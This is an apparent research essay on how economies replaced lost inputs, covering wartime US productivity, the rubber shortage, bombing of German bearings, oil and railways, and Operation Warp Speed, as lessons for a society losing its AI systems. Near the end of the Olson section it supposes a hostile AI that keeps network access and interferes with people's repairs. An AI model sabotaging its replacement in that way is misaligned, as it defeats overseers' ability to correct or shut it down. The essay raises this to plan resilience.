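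US manufacturing productivity fell by an average of 3.7 per cent a year from 1941 to 1944, according to Field (2023) in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. From 1941 to 1945 the average fall was 5.1 per cent a year, which implies that manufacturing was about 18 per cent less productive at the end of the war than at the beginning. The longer period includes the winding down of war production, which would have disrupted factories again.

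Field blames the abrupt change in what factories made, the habits firms acquired in an economy of shortages, and the loss of raw materials to enemy action. Factories hoarded supplies and stood idle when one part failed to arrive. Changing products disrupts production even in peacetime. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars a year to 400,000 before recovering. Rockoff recounts that Field uses this episode to illustrate the disruption the war caused in much of the economy at once.

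### How costs can fall while productivity falls

Field explains the apparent contradiction with two heavy bombers. Suppose a factory needs 30,000 hours to build its first B-24 and 20,000 to build its last. It then stops to retool for the larger B-29, which takes 90,000 hours at first and 60,000 by the end. These hours are invented for illustration, though the real B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average. Hours per aircraft fall by a third in each run, so a visitor on almost any working day would see them falling.

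Whether the factory was more productive at the end of the second run than at the end of the first depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the factory still needs 20,000 hours to build the equivalent of one B-24, and productivity has not changed. If it is worth two, the factory now needs 30,000 hours, and productivity has fallen by a third.

The B-29 flew further and carried more than earlier bombers and had a pressurized cabin, but only the government bought heavy bombers, so there was no market price for these improvements. Commerce Department officials lacked the data to value them and assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production is no better a measure of output growth, because by 1944 more than half of it was based on hours worked, which officials had adjusted upward for an assumed rate of productivity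 growth.

Field's wartime figures have a related weakness, since he uses consumer prices to value goods that consumers never bought. He accepts that they are less certain than the estimate for 1941 to 1948, which compares two years of mostly civilian production. Written records of shortages and hoarding make a wartime decline likely, but 5.1 per cent is a rough figure.

### The case that the war raised productivity

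The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war permanently raised American productivity. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he calls the case for an "economic miracle" overwhelming. He argues that firms keep a better method once they have found it because, as he puts it, "People do not forget." He thinks the lesson of the shipyards extends to all of manufacturing, because every part of it had made military equipment or components and could use that knowledge in peacetime.

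Field replies that most of the learning applied to particular products, nearly all of which factories had stopped making by the end of 1945. He does find that productivity in private business outside farming rose by 1.29 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, but the main gains came in shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had received little new equipment during the war. These businesses may be better evidence of adaptive capacity than the shipyards, since they improved despite the shortage. However, they had lost access to capital but still knew how to do their work.

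Crafts (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a review article with the same title as Gordon's book, agrees with Gordon that productivity growth peaked in the mid-twentieth century. He is not persuaded that the war caused a great leap forward.

Ilzetzki's aircraft study is the most careful evidence for Gordon's side. It uses monthly records from 61 plants making 83 models. Because efficient plants attract orders, Ilzetzki predicted demand at each plant from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. The armed services chose between bombers and fighters for military reasons, so a change in that choice could raise orders at a plant regardless of how well it was run.

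Ilzetzki (2024) reports that extra government orders raised productivity, especially in plants already near capacity. In the 2023 working paper version, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Plants that had used their buildings and machines most intensively at the start of the war gained about twice as much as the others. Managers under pressure switched from building aircraft almost by hand to using production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to keep workers from missing work or quitting. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

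These findings are compatible with Field's. Ilzetzki compares plants and treats each redesigned aircraft as a new product, so the results largely exclude the cost of switching between products. Field's estimates include that cost. Gordon's argument depends on a stronger claim, that the gains spread across manufacturing and lasted, and the 1948 figures are evidence against it.

Learning by necessity also complicates the idea that fast substitution needs slack, because the plants with the least slack improved most. But a plant can be at full capacity while the wider economy still has unused resources. The same aircraft industry took on about two and a half times as much labour and floor space after January 1942.

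### What lower productivity means for the argument

The United States armed itself and its allies while its factories were probably becoming less efficient. An industry whose productivity drops by 18 per cent needs about 23 per cent more labour and capital to make the same amount, and the country could add far more than that to the few industries that mattered. Rockoff argues that if the war effort was not a miracle, a country can repeat it through hard work and spending, and he recommends doing so to replace fossil fuels. The same reasoning supports the case that people could cope without AI, since a plan that needs only more workers and equipment is safer than one that needs a breakthrough.

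A society that had handed much of its work to AI might have millions of unemployed people, and so more spare labor than America had in 1940. But it might not have enough engineers to direct them or designs for them to follow. Before Pearl Harbor, American manufacturers had finished designing every aircraft that saw major service in the war, and in Field's view, wartime production mainly applied methods that firms had learned by making cars and refrigerators.

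The number of essential activities disrupted at once would also matter. Suppose services such as hospitals, power and transport employ 30 per cent of a country's workers, and losing AI halves each worker's output. Keeping those services at their old level would take another 30 per cent of the workforce. The fall in American unemployment between May 1940 and August 1945 supplied 9.4 per cent, so most of the extra workers would have to come from other jobs, and they would need training before they could help.

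## Cases of a lost input: rubber, ball bearings and wartime food

By April 1942 Japan had conquered nearly all the rubber-growing areas of Southeast Asia, and the United States had lost 97 per cent of its supply of natural rubber. About 70 per cent of the country's rubber went into tyres, for which there was no satisfactory substitute. Tyre makers had lost the main input to their existing product, which put them closer to the position of a society that has lost AI than the car makers, who were switching to new products.

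### Getting through the rubber shortage

The country got through 1942 and most of 1943 on its stockpile. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) gives the figures below in long tons (2,240 pounds). The main synthetic rubber required butadiene, a gas that no American company made commercially, so the opening dates of the butadiene plants are a good guide to when synthetic rubber became available.

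| Year | Rubber used (long tons) | Stock of natural rubber (long tons) | New butadiene plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 591,000 | 125,800 | None |
| 1941 | 781,259 | Still growing | None |
| 1942 | 394,442 | 634,152 in April, the peak | None |
| 1943 | 488,525 | 139,594 in December | Five, from February to August |
| 1944 | 710,783 | 93,650 in December | Three, from February to August |

At the 1941 rate of use, the April stock would have lasted less than ten months, until around the end of January 1943, just before the first butadiene plant opened. At the lower 1942 rate, it would have lasted about nineteen months, until November 1943, when five plants were running. Imports helped only a little, as the 583,053 tons that arrived between 1942 and 1945 were 57 per cent of the 1941 total.

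Field puts total wartime output of synthetic rubber at about 1.34 million tons. The butadiene made by the end of June 1944 was enough for only about 570,000 tons, so more than half of the rubber must have been made in the last fourteen months of the war.

In August 1942 Roosevelt vetoed a bill, popular with farm-state senators, that called for rubber made from crops or timber. He asked the financier Bernard Baruch and the presidents of Harvard and MIT to study the problem, and they reported in five weeks. Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942), in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, warned of "both a military and a civilian collapse". They added the stock on 1 July 1942 to the imports they expected by the start of 1944, and subtracted what the armed forces and other essential users would need:

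578,000 + 53,000 − 842,000 = −211,000 tons

This sum allowed nothing for the tyres of the country's 27 million private cars, which were wearing out eight times faster than owners could replace them. The tyres already on the road contained about a million tons of rubber, more than the government's whole stockpile. To make them last, the committee proposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which it expected to lengthen tyre life by nearly 40 per cent, and a cut in average driving to 5,000 miles a year. Motorists had averaged about 9,000 miles before the war and had already cut this to 6,700, largely because they feared they could not get new tyres.

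Officials had no practical way to check how far each person drove, so the committee recommended rationing petrol nationwide, purely to save rubber. Nationwide rationing began in December 1942. A year later, the stock of natural rubber was still above the committee's safe minimum of 100,000 tons.

Other replacements for Asian rubber mostly came too late or in small amounts. Officials hoped for 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 but got 32,800. Guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, grows well in the American Southwest but takes four years to mature. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, recommended subsidizing 400,000 acres of it in case a war cut off Asian supplies, but his report vanished. Congress did not fund planting until March 1942, and farmers later ploughed up most of the crop before it yielded much rubber.

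### Alcohol, petroleum and a lost year

Synthetic rubber was a realistic option only because chemists had done most of the research before the war. The main American type, GR-S, combined three parts butadiene with one part styrene. German companies already made it as Buna-S, and Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American rights through its agreements with the German firm IG Farben. DuPont was selling neoprene, a speciality rubber. The Soviet Union had made synthetic rubber for more than ten years and offered in February 1942 to share what it knew. American officials had still not taken up the offer in September, and the committee could get no satisfactory explanation.

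Butadiene could be made from petroleum or from alcohol, which distillers could make from grain. Standard Oil designed the programme around petroleum, which was expected to provide cheaper rubber after the war and a market for refinery by-products. But nobody had tested the petroleum process on a large scale, and its plants needed more valves, pumps and stainless steel than alcohol plants did, when every other war project needed them too. The country already had whiskey distilleries to make alcohol and huge grain surpluses left over from the Depression, but the War Production Board's plan of March 1942 called for 600,000 tons of GR-S a year with only 40,000 from alcohol. In May the board raised the alcohol portion to 220,000 tons after finding distilling capacity it had overlooked.

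The change was fortunate, because by the end of June 1944 the alcohol plants had made 321,370 of the country's 425,360 tons of butadiene, or 76 per cent. The first of them had produced about a third more than its rated capacity, while the largest petroleum plant, which did not open until February 1944, was running well below its rated capacity. The Baruch committee had also resisted demands to drop one process for another. It told the government that it could add new processes but should keep building every plant already approved, since changing the plans again would cause further delay.

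Much of the delay had happened before Pearl Harbor. Officials had a plan for synthetic rubber by November 1940 and knew the plants would take about 18 months to build. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled the plan in February 1941 because he thought the plants were an expensive precaution. His office claimed the stockpile would last three years. When Japan attacked, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. The first one opened 14 months later. That was fast, but it might have opened around mid-1942 if construction had started in late 1940.

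Field argues that a bigger stockpile would have been better than either kind of plant. Buying another 1.34 million tons, enough to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war, would have cost about $600 million at 20 cents a pound, and storing it another $180 million. Building and running the synthetic plants cost about $2.16 billion. The estimate may be too favourable to stockpiling. Asian growers had spare capacity, but the United States already imported about a million tons in 1941, so buying another 1.34 million in the years just before the war would have increased orders hugely and might have pushed the price above 20 cents. Rubber also keeps for only three to five years. Even at twice the price, though, stockpiling could still have been cheaper than the synthetic plants.

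Historians disagree about how much harm the shortage did. In November 1945 the official in charge of rubber programmes said the shortage had delayed no military operation, but Field doubts this. He estimates that an invasion of France in 1943 would have needed about 222,000 tons more rubber than the country used that year. Emptying the stockpile would still have left a shortfall of about 83,000 tons. He also names a lack of landing craft as an obstacle, so rubber alone does not explain why the invasion waited until 1944.

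Synthetic rubber was also an imperfect replacement. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber for most products and could not use it in some aircraft and heavy truck tyres. The blends took up to a third more labour to process, and from January to August 1944 a shortage of milling machinery limited how many rubber goods the country could make. Field thinks the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946.

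### Ball bearings and the raids on Schweinfurt

In 1943 Allied air planners looked for components that German arms factories could not do without. One they chose was ball bearings, which reduce friction between the moving parts of engines and other machines. About half of Germany's output came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) describes the raids that followed, based on German records and interviews with German officials.

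On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt. In September its plants made 35 per cent of their pre-raid output. If output elsewhere held steady, Germany's production of bearings had fallen by about a third. A second raid on 14 October again caused severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They could not sustain losses on that scale and did not return for four months.

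During those months the German government appointed an official with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials, and he began moving production to scattered sites. Bombs had damaged the factory buildings more than the machines, so managers could set up much of the equipment elsewhere. Engineers redesigned weapons to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. Germany could also buy bearings from neutral Sweden, which depended on Germany for most basic goods, as Golson found in *The Economics of Neutrality*. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its earlier level. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

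Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, was less dismissive. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a page on a military history website, reprints answers he gave Allied questioners in July 1945. He said that bombing the chemical industry alone could have left Germany defenceless, and he named ball bearings and power stations as similar targets. His view is consistent with the Survey's finding, because the Survey assessed the raids that took place and Speer was describing what heavier or longer attacks might have done. He had reasons to impress his captors with his understanding of the war economy, but the four-month pause clearly helped the people repairing the plants.

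### Oil and railways, where substitution failed

The attacks on German oil had a different result, although the repair crews worked just as hard. Germany's main source of fuel was 13 synthetic fuel plants, which produced about 310,000 tons a month before the raids of May 1944, 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. The government put as many as 350,000 people to work rebuilding and dispersing the industry, but the plants were too large and complex to break up into small units.

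Bombers first hit Leuna, the largest plant, on 12 May, and workers had some production going again about ten days later. Bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July workers had restored it to 75 per cent of capacity. Another raid stopped production on 7 July. Workers restarted the plant in two days, but a further raid shut it down on 20 July. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times in all, and despite the quick repairs, its average output from the first raid to the end of the war was only 9 per cent of capacity.

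German fuel stocks lasted about six months. The loss also reduced supplies of fertilizer and explosives, because the oil plants made much of the nitrogen used in both. Nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month to 20,000 during 1944. The government first protected ammunition by cutting farmers' share, which had been 54 per cent in the previous crop year. By the end of 1944 there was little left to take from farmers, and munitions workers were filling shells partly with rock salt.

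The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged the attack on transport to be the decisive blow to the German economy. The railways had entered the war with more track and yards than they needed, and canals and rivers carried over a fifth of the country's freight. From September 1944 the Allies bombed both the railways and the waterways, which removed the obvious alternative to rail. Lorries carried less than 3 per cent of freight and could not take over. The number of railway wagons loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August to 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 by early March 1945.

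Mierzejewski (2017), in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, describes the railways as central to Speer's production system, because factories everywhere depended on coal that came by train or barge. Locomotives also ran on coal, and as deliveries failed, the railways seized coal meant for other users. Even so, by February their reserves had dropped from 18 days' supply to four and a half. Some industries still had generous stocks of steel when the economy collapsed, but they lacked coal and transport.

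The planners also misjudged power stations. They spared the stations partly because they believed the German grid could make up for losses in one region with electricity from another. The Survey concluded that the system had been precarious all along and that losing 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 per cent of its capacity. Well-informed people had therefore overrated the importance of ball bearings and underrated that of electricity. A government deciding which of its AI systems it could safely lose might make similar mistakes, even with better information than an enemy has.

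### Olson's argument about food

The economist Mancur Olson offered a general explanation for why cutting off an "essential" good so often achieves less than the attacker expects. His main example was Britain's food supply. On the eve of the First World War, Britain imported more than half its calories and about four-fifths of its wheat and flour. The banker Ivan Bloch had predicted in 1899 that England would run out of food after three months of a modern war (Harrison 2023). Yet Britain came through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine.

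In his 1963 book *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage*, Olson argued that people who expected the loss of one commodity to cripple an economy were assuming that nothing could replace it, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU. Olson thought this assumption was wrong even for food. People need to eat, but they do not need any particular food from any particular place, and much of a rich country's peacetime use of food is a luxury.

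Suppose a country has 100 units of grain, measured in calories. People eat 50 as bread and feed 50 to animals, which return 10 as meat and milk, so people get 60 units of food. A blockade then removes 40 units of grain. If the country cuts bread and animal feed by 40 per cent each, people get 30 units from bread and 6 from animals, so their food also falls by 40 per cent. If it makes all the remaining grain into bread, people still get 60 units. These numbers are invented, and they ignore protein and the value of keeping some animals alive, but the example shows how a country can lose 40 per cent of a vital good and keep its most important use intact.

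Rubber fits the argument well. Americans had no substitute for a truck tyre, but much of their driving was for pleasure or convenience, and cutting it saved rubber for the army. German engineers adapted similarly by redesigning equipment to use other bearings.

But Olson's reasoning depends on certain conditions, and the British cases met nearly all of them. Britain never lost all of its imports. Farmers, millers and bakers kept their skills and could learn from prices or government orders what to change, and ships and trains could carry the food to where people were hungry. Taking an input from less important uses also works only until those uses have none left to give up, as happened with German farmers' nitrogen. Olson's argument no longer applied where the trains stopped, because reassigning one factory's steel to another did little good if nobody could deliver it.

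Three British wars are also a small sample, and Britain was a rich country with a powerful navy. The wars are strong evidence that a society can survive losing an important good, but much weaker evidence that it can do without any good it might lose.

### Whether AI is more like rubber or the railways

Some uses of AI are as dispensable as pleasure driving. A company could wait if it lost the AI that writes its advertisements or recommends its films, and its staff might be free to help elsewhere. If a government still trusted some AI systems, it could ration computing power as Washington rationed petrol, giving priority to hospitals and power companies. Olson's argument is most persuasive here, since the average use of AI is surely less important than the most important one.

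A government could also stockpile copies of older software, paper records and perhaps an earlier AI model that experts had tested thoroughly. Unlike rubber, a copy of a model does not decay, but it needs chips and electricity to run, and it might share the fault that made the newer model dangerous. People who can do the work without AI are a better reserve, though they lose their skills if they stop practising. Field's estimate for rubber suggests that a reserve can be cheap compared with an emergency programme. But Jones refused to pay for a rubber reserve, and other officials may also regard reserves as a waste until they need them.

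But a society may also rely on AI to plan the rearrangement. During the rubber shortage, officials could still count tyres, tell distillers to make alcohol and change the speed limit, whereas a society dependent on AI would have lost some of the systems it used for such planning. The German railways, which needed coal to deliver coal, are the nearest wartime parallel.

The parallel is imperfect, because bombs destroyed bridges and canals, whereas a faulty AI system might leave the tracks and trains intact. If there were still enough dispatchers, they could then run a slower service by telephone. The United States also converted its car industry before it had the Controlled Materials Plan or any other good way of sharing out metal, so people can put up with poor coordination for a while, though how long they could do so after losing AI would depend on what stopped working first.

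A hostile AI would make the problem harder if it could keep interfering with repairs. German managers at Schweinfurt had four months without a raid to move machines, while those at Leuna often had only days between raids. People replacing an AI system that still had access to their networks could be in a position like Leuna's, and they would have to cut off that access before they could rely on anything they rebuilt.

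## Programme audits: Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, was an American government programme to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of Covid-19 vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine for emergency use on 11 December, 210 days after the announcement, and a second a week later. Before the pandemic, the fastest new vaccine to reach the market, for mumps, had taken more than four years, according to *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022), an account by members of the programme's military staff.

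American car makers in 1942 were learning to make weapons that engineers had mostly already designed. By contrast, no Covid-19 vaccine existed when the pandemic began, so people often cite Operation Warp Speed as proof that a society can invent what it needs in time. How well it supports that claim depends on how much of the inventing took place in 2020.

### How the programme saved time

The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense jointly ran the programme. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), led the science, and Gustave Perna, an army general, led operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the programme from July 2020.

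The two departments backed six vaccines on three *platforms*, which are general methods of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, so the body's cells made the spike. Janssen and AstraZeneca put similar instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership made vaccines that contained the spike protein itself.

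Officials spread their money across platforms because vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason. Suppose that each platform has a 50 per cent chance of working against the virus, and that each vaccine on a working platform has a 60 per cent chance of success. If all six vaccines use one platform, the chance that at least one succeeds is

0.5 × (1 − 0.4^6) = 49.8 per cent.

A pair of vaccines on one platform has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^2) = 42 per cent chance of producing a success. With three such pairs on different platforms, the chance of at least one success is

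1 − 0.58^3 = 80.5 per cent.

The probabilities are invented, but six replacement AI models trained the same way would carry the same risk as six vaccines built on one platform.

The programme saved more time by overlapping the trials. Companies usually test a vaccine for safety on fewer than 100 people (phase 1), then on dozens to hundreds (phase 2), and finally on thousands to see whether it prevents disease (phase 3). GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that one company took three weeks to review its phase 2 results before starting phase 3, a step the company said would normally take six months. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before finishing phase 1, though all of them first collected early safety data from a small number of people. Some also began human trials before completing their animal studies, relying on results from older vaccines on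 the same platform. One company had more than ten earlier animal safety studies.

Each phase 3 trial had about 30,000 volunteers or more, because larger trials produce results sooner. Researchers have to wait until enough people have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. If they need 150 cases, and 0.5 per cent of the 15,000 people who received a placebo fall ill each month, the wait is about two months. It would be 20 months if the trial were a tenth of the size, or if the virus were ten times rarer. Widespread infection in the United States therefore made the vaccines quicker to test.

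Some waiting was unavoidable because volunteers needed two doses of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, three or four weeks apart, and the FDA based its emergency decisions on a median of two months of monitoring after the second dose. A normal licence application would include at least six months of monitoring.

Companies also began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. Few would normally do this, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. The government took on much of the financial risk, and by January 2021 five of the six companies were manufacturing at commercial scale.

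### Moderna's funding and Pfizer's order

The two companies behind the first authorized vaccines had quite different arrangements with the government. Moderna, a small firm that had never brought a product to market, had help from scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in designing its vaccine. It received about $955 million of federal money for development and trials, and in August 2020 the government agreed to pay it about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses.

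Pfizer paid for its own research and development, though its German partner BioNTech, which had developed the vaccine's technology, received development money from the German government. In a July 2020 contract, the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, paying as Pfizer delivered them and only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that, according to officials, this contract obliged the government to buy the doses even if a rival vaccine proved cheaper or more effective.

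A purchase contract leaves the company with the risk of failure. Suppose a vaccine costs $1 billion to develop and has a 25 per cent chance of success. A company that is paid only for a successful vaccine needs a payment of at least $4 billion above its production costs to break even on average, and it must find the $1 billion for development itself. Pfizer could do that, but Moderna probably couldn't have in time.

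Pfizer developed the first authorized vaccine without American development grants, so the grants were not essential to getting a vaccine in 2020. Without them, however, the country would probably have waited longer for its second vaccine and had fewer doses in the first months of 2021. Purchase contracts would help a government that had lost AI only if some companies still had the money and staff to start work before being paid.

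### Supplies, priority ratings and military staff

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give contracts priority ratings, as it did in the Second World War. By December 2020 officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. One company used its rating to get lipids, bags and filters ahead of other customers.

The wartime rating system broke down when too many contracts got the top grade. Vaccine officials had an easier job because their six products needed many of the same supplies, and they drew up a common list of critical ones. Even so, one company reported that its suppliers found ratings disruptive because the ratings gave them less freedom to plan production efficiently. The programme's handbook warned that the Defense Production Act was "not a miracle solution". Factories that put medicines into vials had little spare capacity even before the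 pandemic, so using them for vaccines left less capacity for other life-saving drugs.

Military staff did much of the practical coordination. Hall and Packard describe six logisticians who worked at key points in the supply chain and dealt with shortages as they arose. A daily meeting brought together the companies, the federal agencies and the 64 states, territories and cities that would receive vaccines. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who had to install and certify equipment.

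The programme's formal planning was weaker. When GAO examined the master schedule in June 2021, about 41 per cent of the unfinished tasks had no link to the tasks that depended on them. According to the schedule, one phase 3 trial could have started 667 days late without delaying the vaccine. Two companies also complained that they had to report the same information to several agencies, though they said coordination improved with time. As in the car industry's conversion, experienced people who could talk to each other seem to have made up for poor plans.

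### What the auditors found

By January 2022 the FDA had authorized three of the six vaccines. The table combines the two GAO audits.

| Company | Platform | Status in January 2021 | Status in January 2022 | Doses ordered by October 2021 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | Authorized for emergency use | Licensed for people aged 16 and over | 600 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorized for emergency use | Authorized for emergency use | 500 |
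| Janssen | Harmless virus | In phase 3 | Authorized for emergency use | 100 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | In phase 3 | Not authorized in the United States | 300 |
| Novavax | Protein | In phase 3 | Not authorized in the United States | 100 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | Phase 3 not yet begun | Not authorized in the United States | 100 |

Of the 1.7 billion doses on order, 500 million, or 29 per cent, were of vaccines that Americans still could not use. This was because the government had ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, which was probably still the right decision.

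The vaccines were developed faster than they could be produced. The official goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By 31 January Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses to the government, 32 per cent of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March. To meet the contracts, they had to release an average of 2.3 million doses a day for the remaining 59 days.

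The goal could be read as 300 million doses or 300 million full courses. Hall and Packard give it as full courses, enough for nearly every American, whereas 300 million doses of a two-dose vaccine would cover only 150 million people. But by September 2021, the government had acquired over 673 million doses of the three authorized vaccines, enough to vaccinate 373 million people.

GAO traced the early shortfall to several causes. Most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy, so companies had to build new plants or stop making something else. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually shipped within a week. Factories also lacked trained people, particularly middle and senior managers. The Department of Defense lent 16 staff to two plants to do quality control until the companies could hire their own.

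The worst manufacturing failure happened at Emergent BioSolutions' plant in Baltimore. The government had been paying Emergent since 2012 to have capacity there ready for a pandemic. In 2020 the plant began making the main ingredients of the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. Early in 2021 workers contaminated a batch of the Janssen ingredient with material from the AstraZeneca vaccine, ruining enough for about 15 million doses. Production stopped in April after an FDA inspection and did not resume until the end of July. Congressional investigators reported in May 2022 that Emergent's quality problems had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, and partly blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover.

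The government had paid for a building and equipment at Emergent, but the plant did not have enough people experienced in making vaccines at the scale required. A reserve kept against the loss of AI could fail in the same way. A hospital might keep paper forms, for example, but have no staff who had ever run a ward with them. The country got through Emergent's failure because Pfizer and Moderna were making their vaccines elsewhere.

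### Decades of work before 2020

Researchers had solved most of the hard scientific problems behind mRNA vaccines before the pandemic began. These vaccines need instructions that cells will follow without severe inflammation, a coating that gets the fragile mRNA into the cell, and a target that the immune system can learn to recognize.

Scientists at the University of Wisconsin and their colleagues showed in 1990 that mouse muscle would make a protein from injected mRNA. But the immune system tended to treat the mRNA as a sign of infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania reported that chemically altering one of the mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. BioNTech was founded in 2008 and Moderna in 2010, and both spent the next decade trying to turn mRNA into medicines.

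The coating came from separate research on fat-like molecules called lipids. During the 1990s and 2000s, chemists developed lipid particles that could carry genetic material into cells without being too toxic. In 2018, the FDA approved the first medicine to deliver RNA this way, a treatment for a rare nerve disease.

Vaccine developers knew what to target from research on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS, which appeared in 2002, and MERS, which appeared in 2012. Both viruses use a spike protein to enter cells. The spike changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognize its original shape. In 2017 a team including NIH scientists reported that they could hold the MERS spike in that shape by replacing two of its amino acids. Pfizer and Moderna both made the equivalent change to the Covid-19 spike.

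The people who ran the trials also had experience. NIH had supported a network of HIV vaccine trial sites since 1999, and in July 2020 it combined that network with three others to recruit volunteers for the Covid-19 trials.

Moderna's vaccine shows how little time the last steps took:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From protein production in mice to mRNA that caused much less inflammation | 1990 to 2005 | 15 years |
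| From the first SARS cases to a method of stabilizing a coronavirus spike | 2002 to 2017 | 15 years |
| From publication of the Covid-19 virus's genetic code to the first volunteer's dose | 11 January to 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| From the first dose to the start of phase 3 | 16 March to 27 July 2020 | 19 weeks |
| From the start of phase 3 to emergency authorization | 27 July to 18 December 2020 | 21 weeks |

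The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine two months before the government announced Operation Warp Speed, so the design did not come from the programme. The programme mainly helped by shortening the testing and starting the manufacturing early.

These dates also bear on what a society would need if it lost AI. In 2020, scientists spent eleven months adapting a technology that was nearly ready, though the events of that year alone could suggest that they had produced a new one. If the pandemic had struck in 2003, no amount of money would have produced an mRNA vaccine within a year, though an older type of vaccine might have been possible.

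### Whether the programme is a model

Some writers think governments can use the programme's method again. In ITIF's *Inside U.S. Industrial Policy and Operation Warp Speed, With David Adler* (2021), a podcast from a Washington think tank, the presenters treat the programme as an example of what industrial policy can do. Adler had called it a new model for such policy. The Institute for Progress's *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* recommends applying the programme's main features to many other federal projects, but warns that the model would not suit every problem.

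The most detailed assessment comes from D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. They consider applying the model to treatments for Alzheimer's disease and machines that remove carbon from the air. They think a crash programme suits problems that are urgent, nationally important and solvable by a specific technology. For less urgent problems, they recommend trying the most promising ideas first and learning from each before paying for the next. They doubt that cancer research is ready for a crash programme, because much of it still depends on basic discoveries that build on one another.

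Their economic case for spending heavily in 2020 is strong. They cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, so ending it one day sooner would have saved more than the $18 billion usually given as the programme's cost. GAO counted at least $29.8 billion in vaccine commitments by September 2021, which is only slightly more than a day's losses. Few other problems would justify paying for six solutions at once, but the sudden loss of AI across a dependent economy might.

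The economist Alex Tabarrok, who had supported the programme from the start, is more sceptical about repeating it in the Marginal Revolution blog post *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022). He argues that the government mostly scaled up things people already knew how to do, such as running trials and making vials. It was also lucky, since the Sanofi vaccine failed and so did many that the government had not backed. For a repeat, he looks for four conditions: known science, regulations that the government can lift, benefits to society far larger than any company's profit, and people who are already highly motivated. He suggests protecting the electricity grid from solar storms, which he thinks meets all but the last condition.

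The virus was also unusually easy to vaccinate against. Most infected people recovered, which suggested that the immune system could clear it, and the spike protein was an obvious target for a vaccine. HIV has neither advantage, and four decades of research have not produced a licensed vaccine against it.

The two readings are closer than they seem. D'Souza and colleagues also say that success required steady investment in science, and Tabarrok agrees that the government's money and haste saved months or years. They differ mainly over how many other problems are as far along as mRNA vaccines were by 2020.

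On Tabarrok's first condition, replacing AI looks fairly promising. Hospitals, ports and banks operated without modern AI within living memory, so a society that lost it would not have to discover how to run them, though it would still need people with the skills. The range of tasks AI performs is a bigger difficulty. In 2020 a single product could do much to restore the economy, so officials could put it ahead of everything else. After losing AI, they would have no such obvious priority.

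Speed also reduced public trust. Hall and Packard report that the rapid rollout made some people more hesitant to be vaccinated, and that planners had wrongly assumed a vaccination campaign would not become political. Perna called the programme's communication strategy "ineffective". People who had just seen AI systems fail might be at least as suspicious of a hurried replacement.

### What happened to the capacity afterwards

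D'Souza and colleagues argue that crash programmes rarely last, because people will work that way only while they feel threatened. They judge that after Slaoui left in early 2021, the programme soon became an ordinary bureaucracy, slow to respond to new variants. GAO found similar problems when the Department of Health and Human Services took over the military's work at the end of 2021. The department had identified staff shortages in four areas, including supply and distribution, but had no documented strategy for addressing them.

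The government later cut its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it ended its backing for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, for which it had promised about $766 million. On 5 August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that his department would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. He said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and that the money would go to other platforms.

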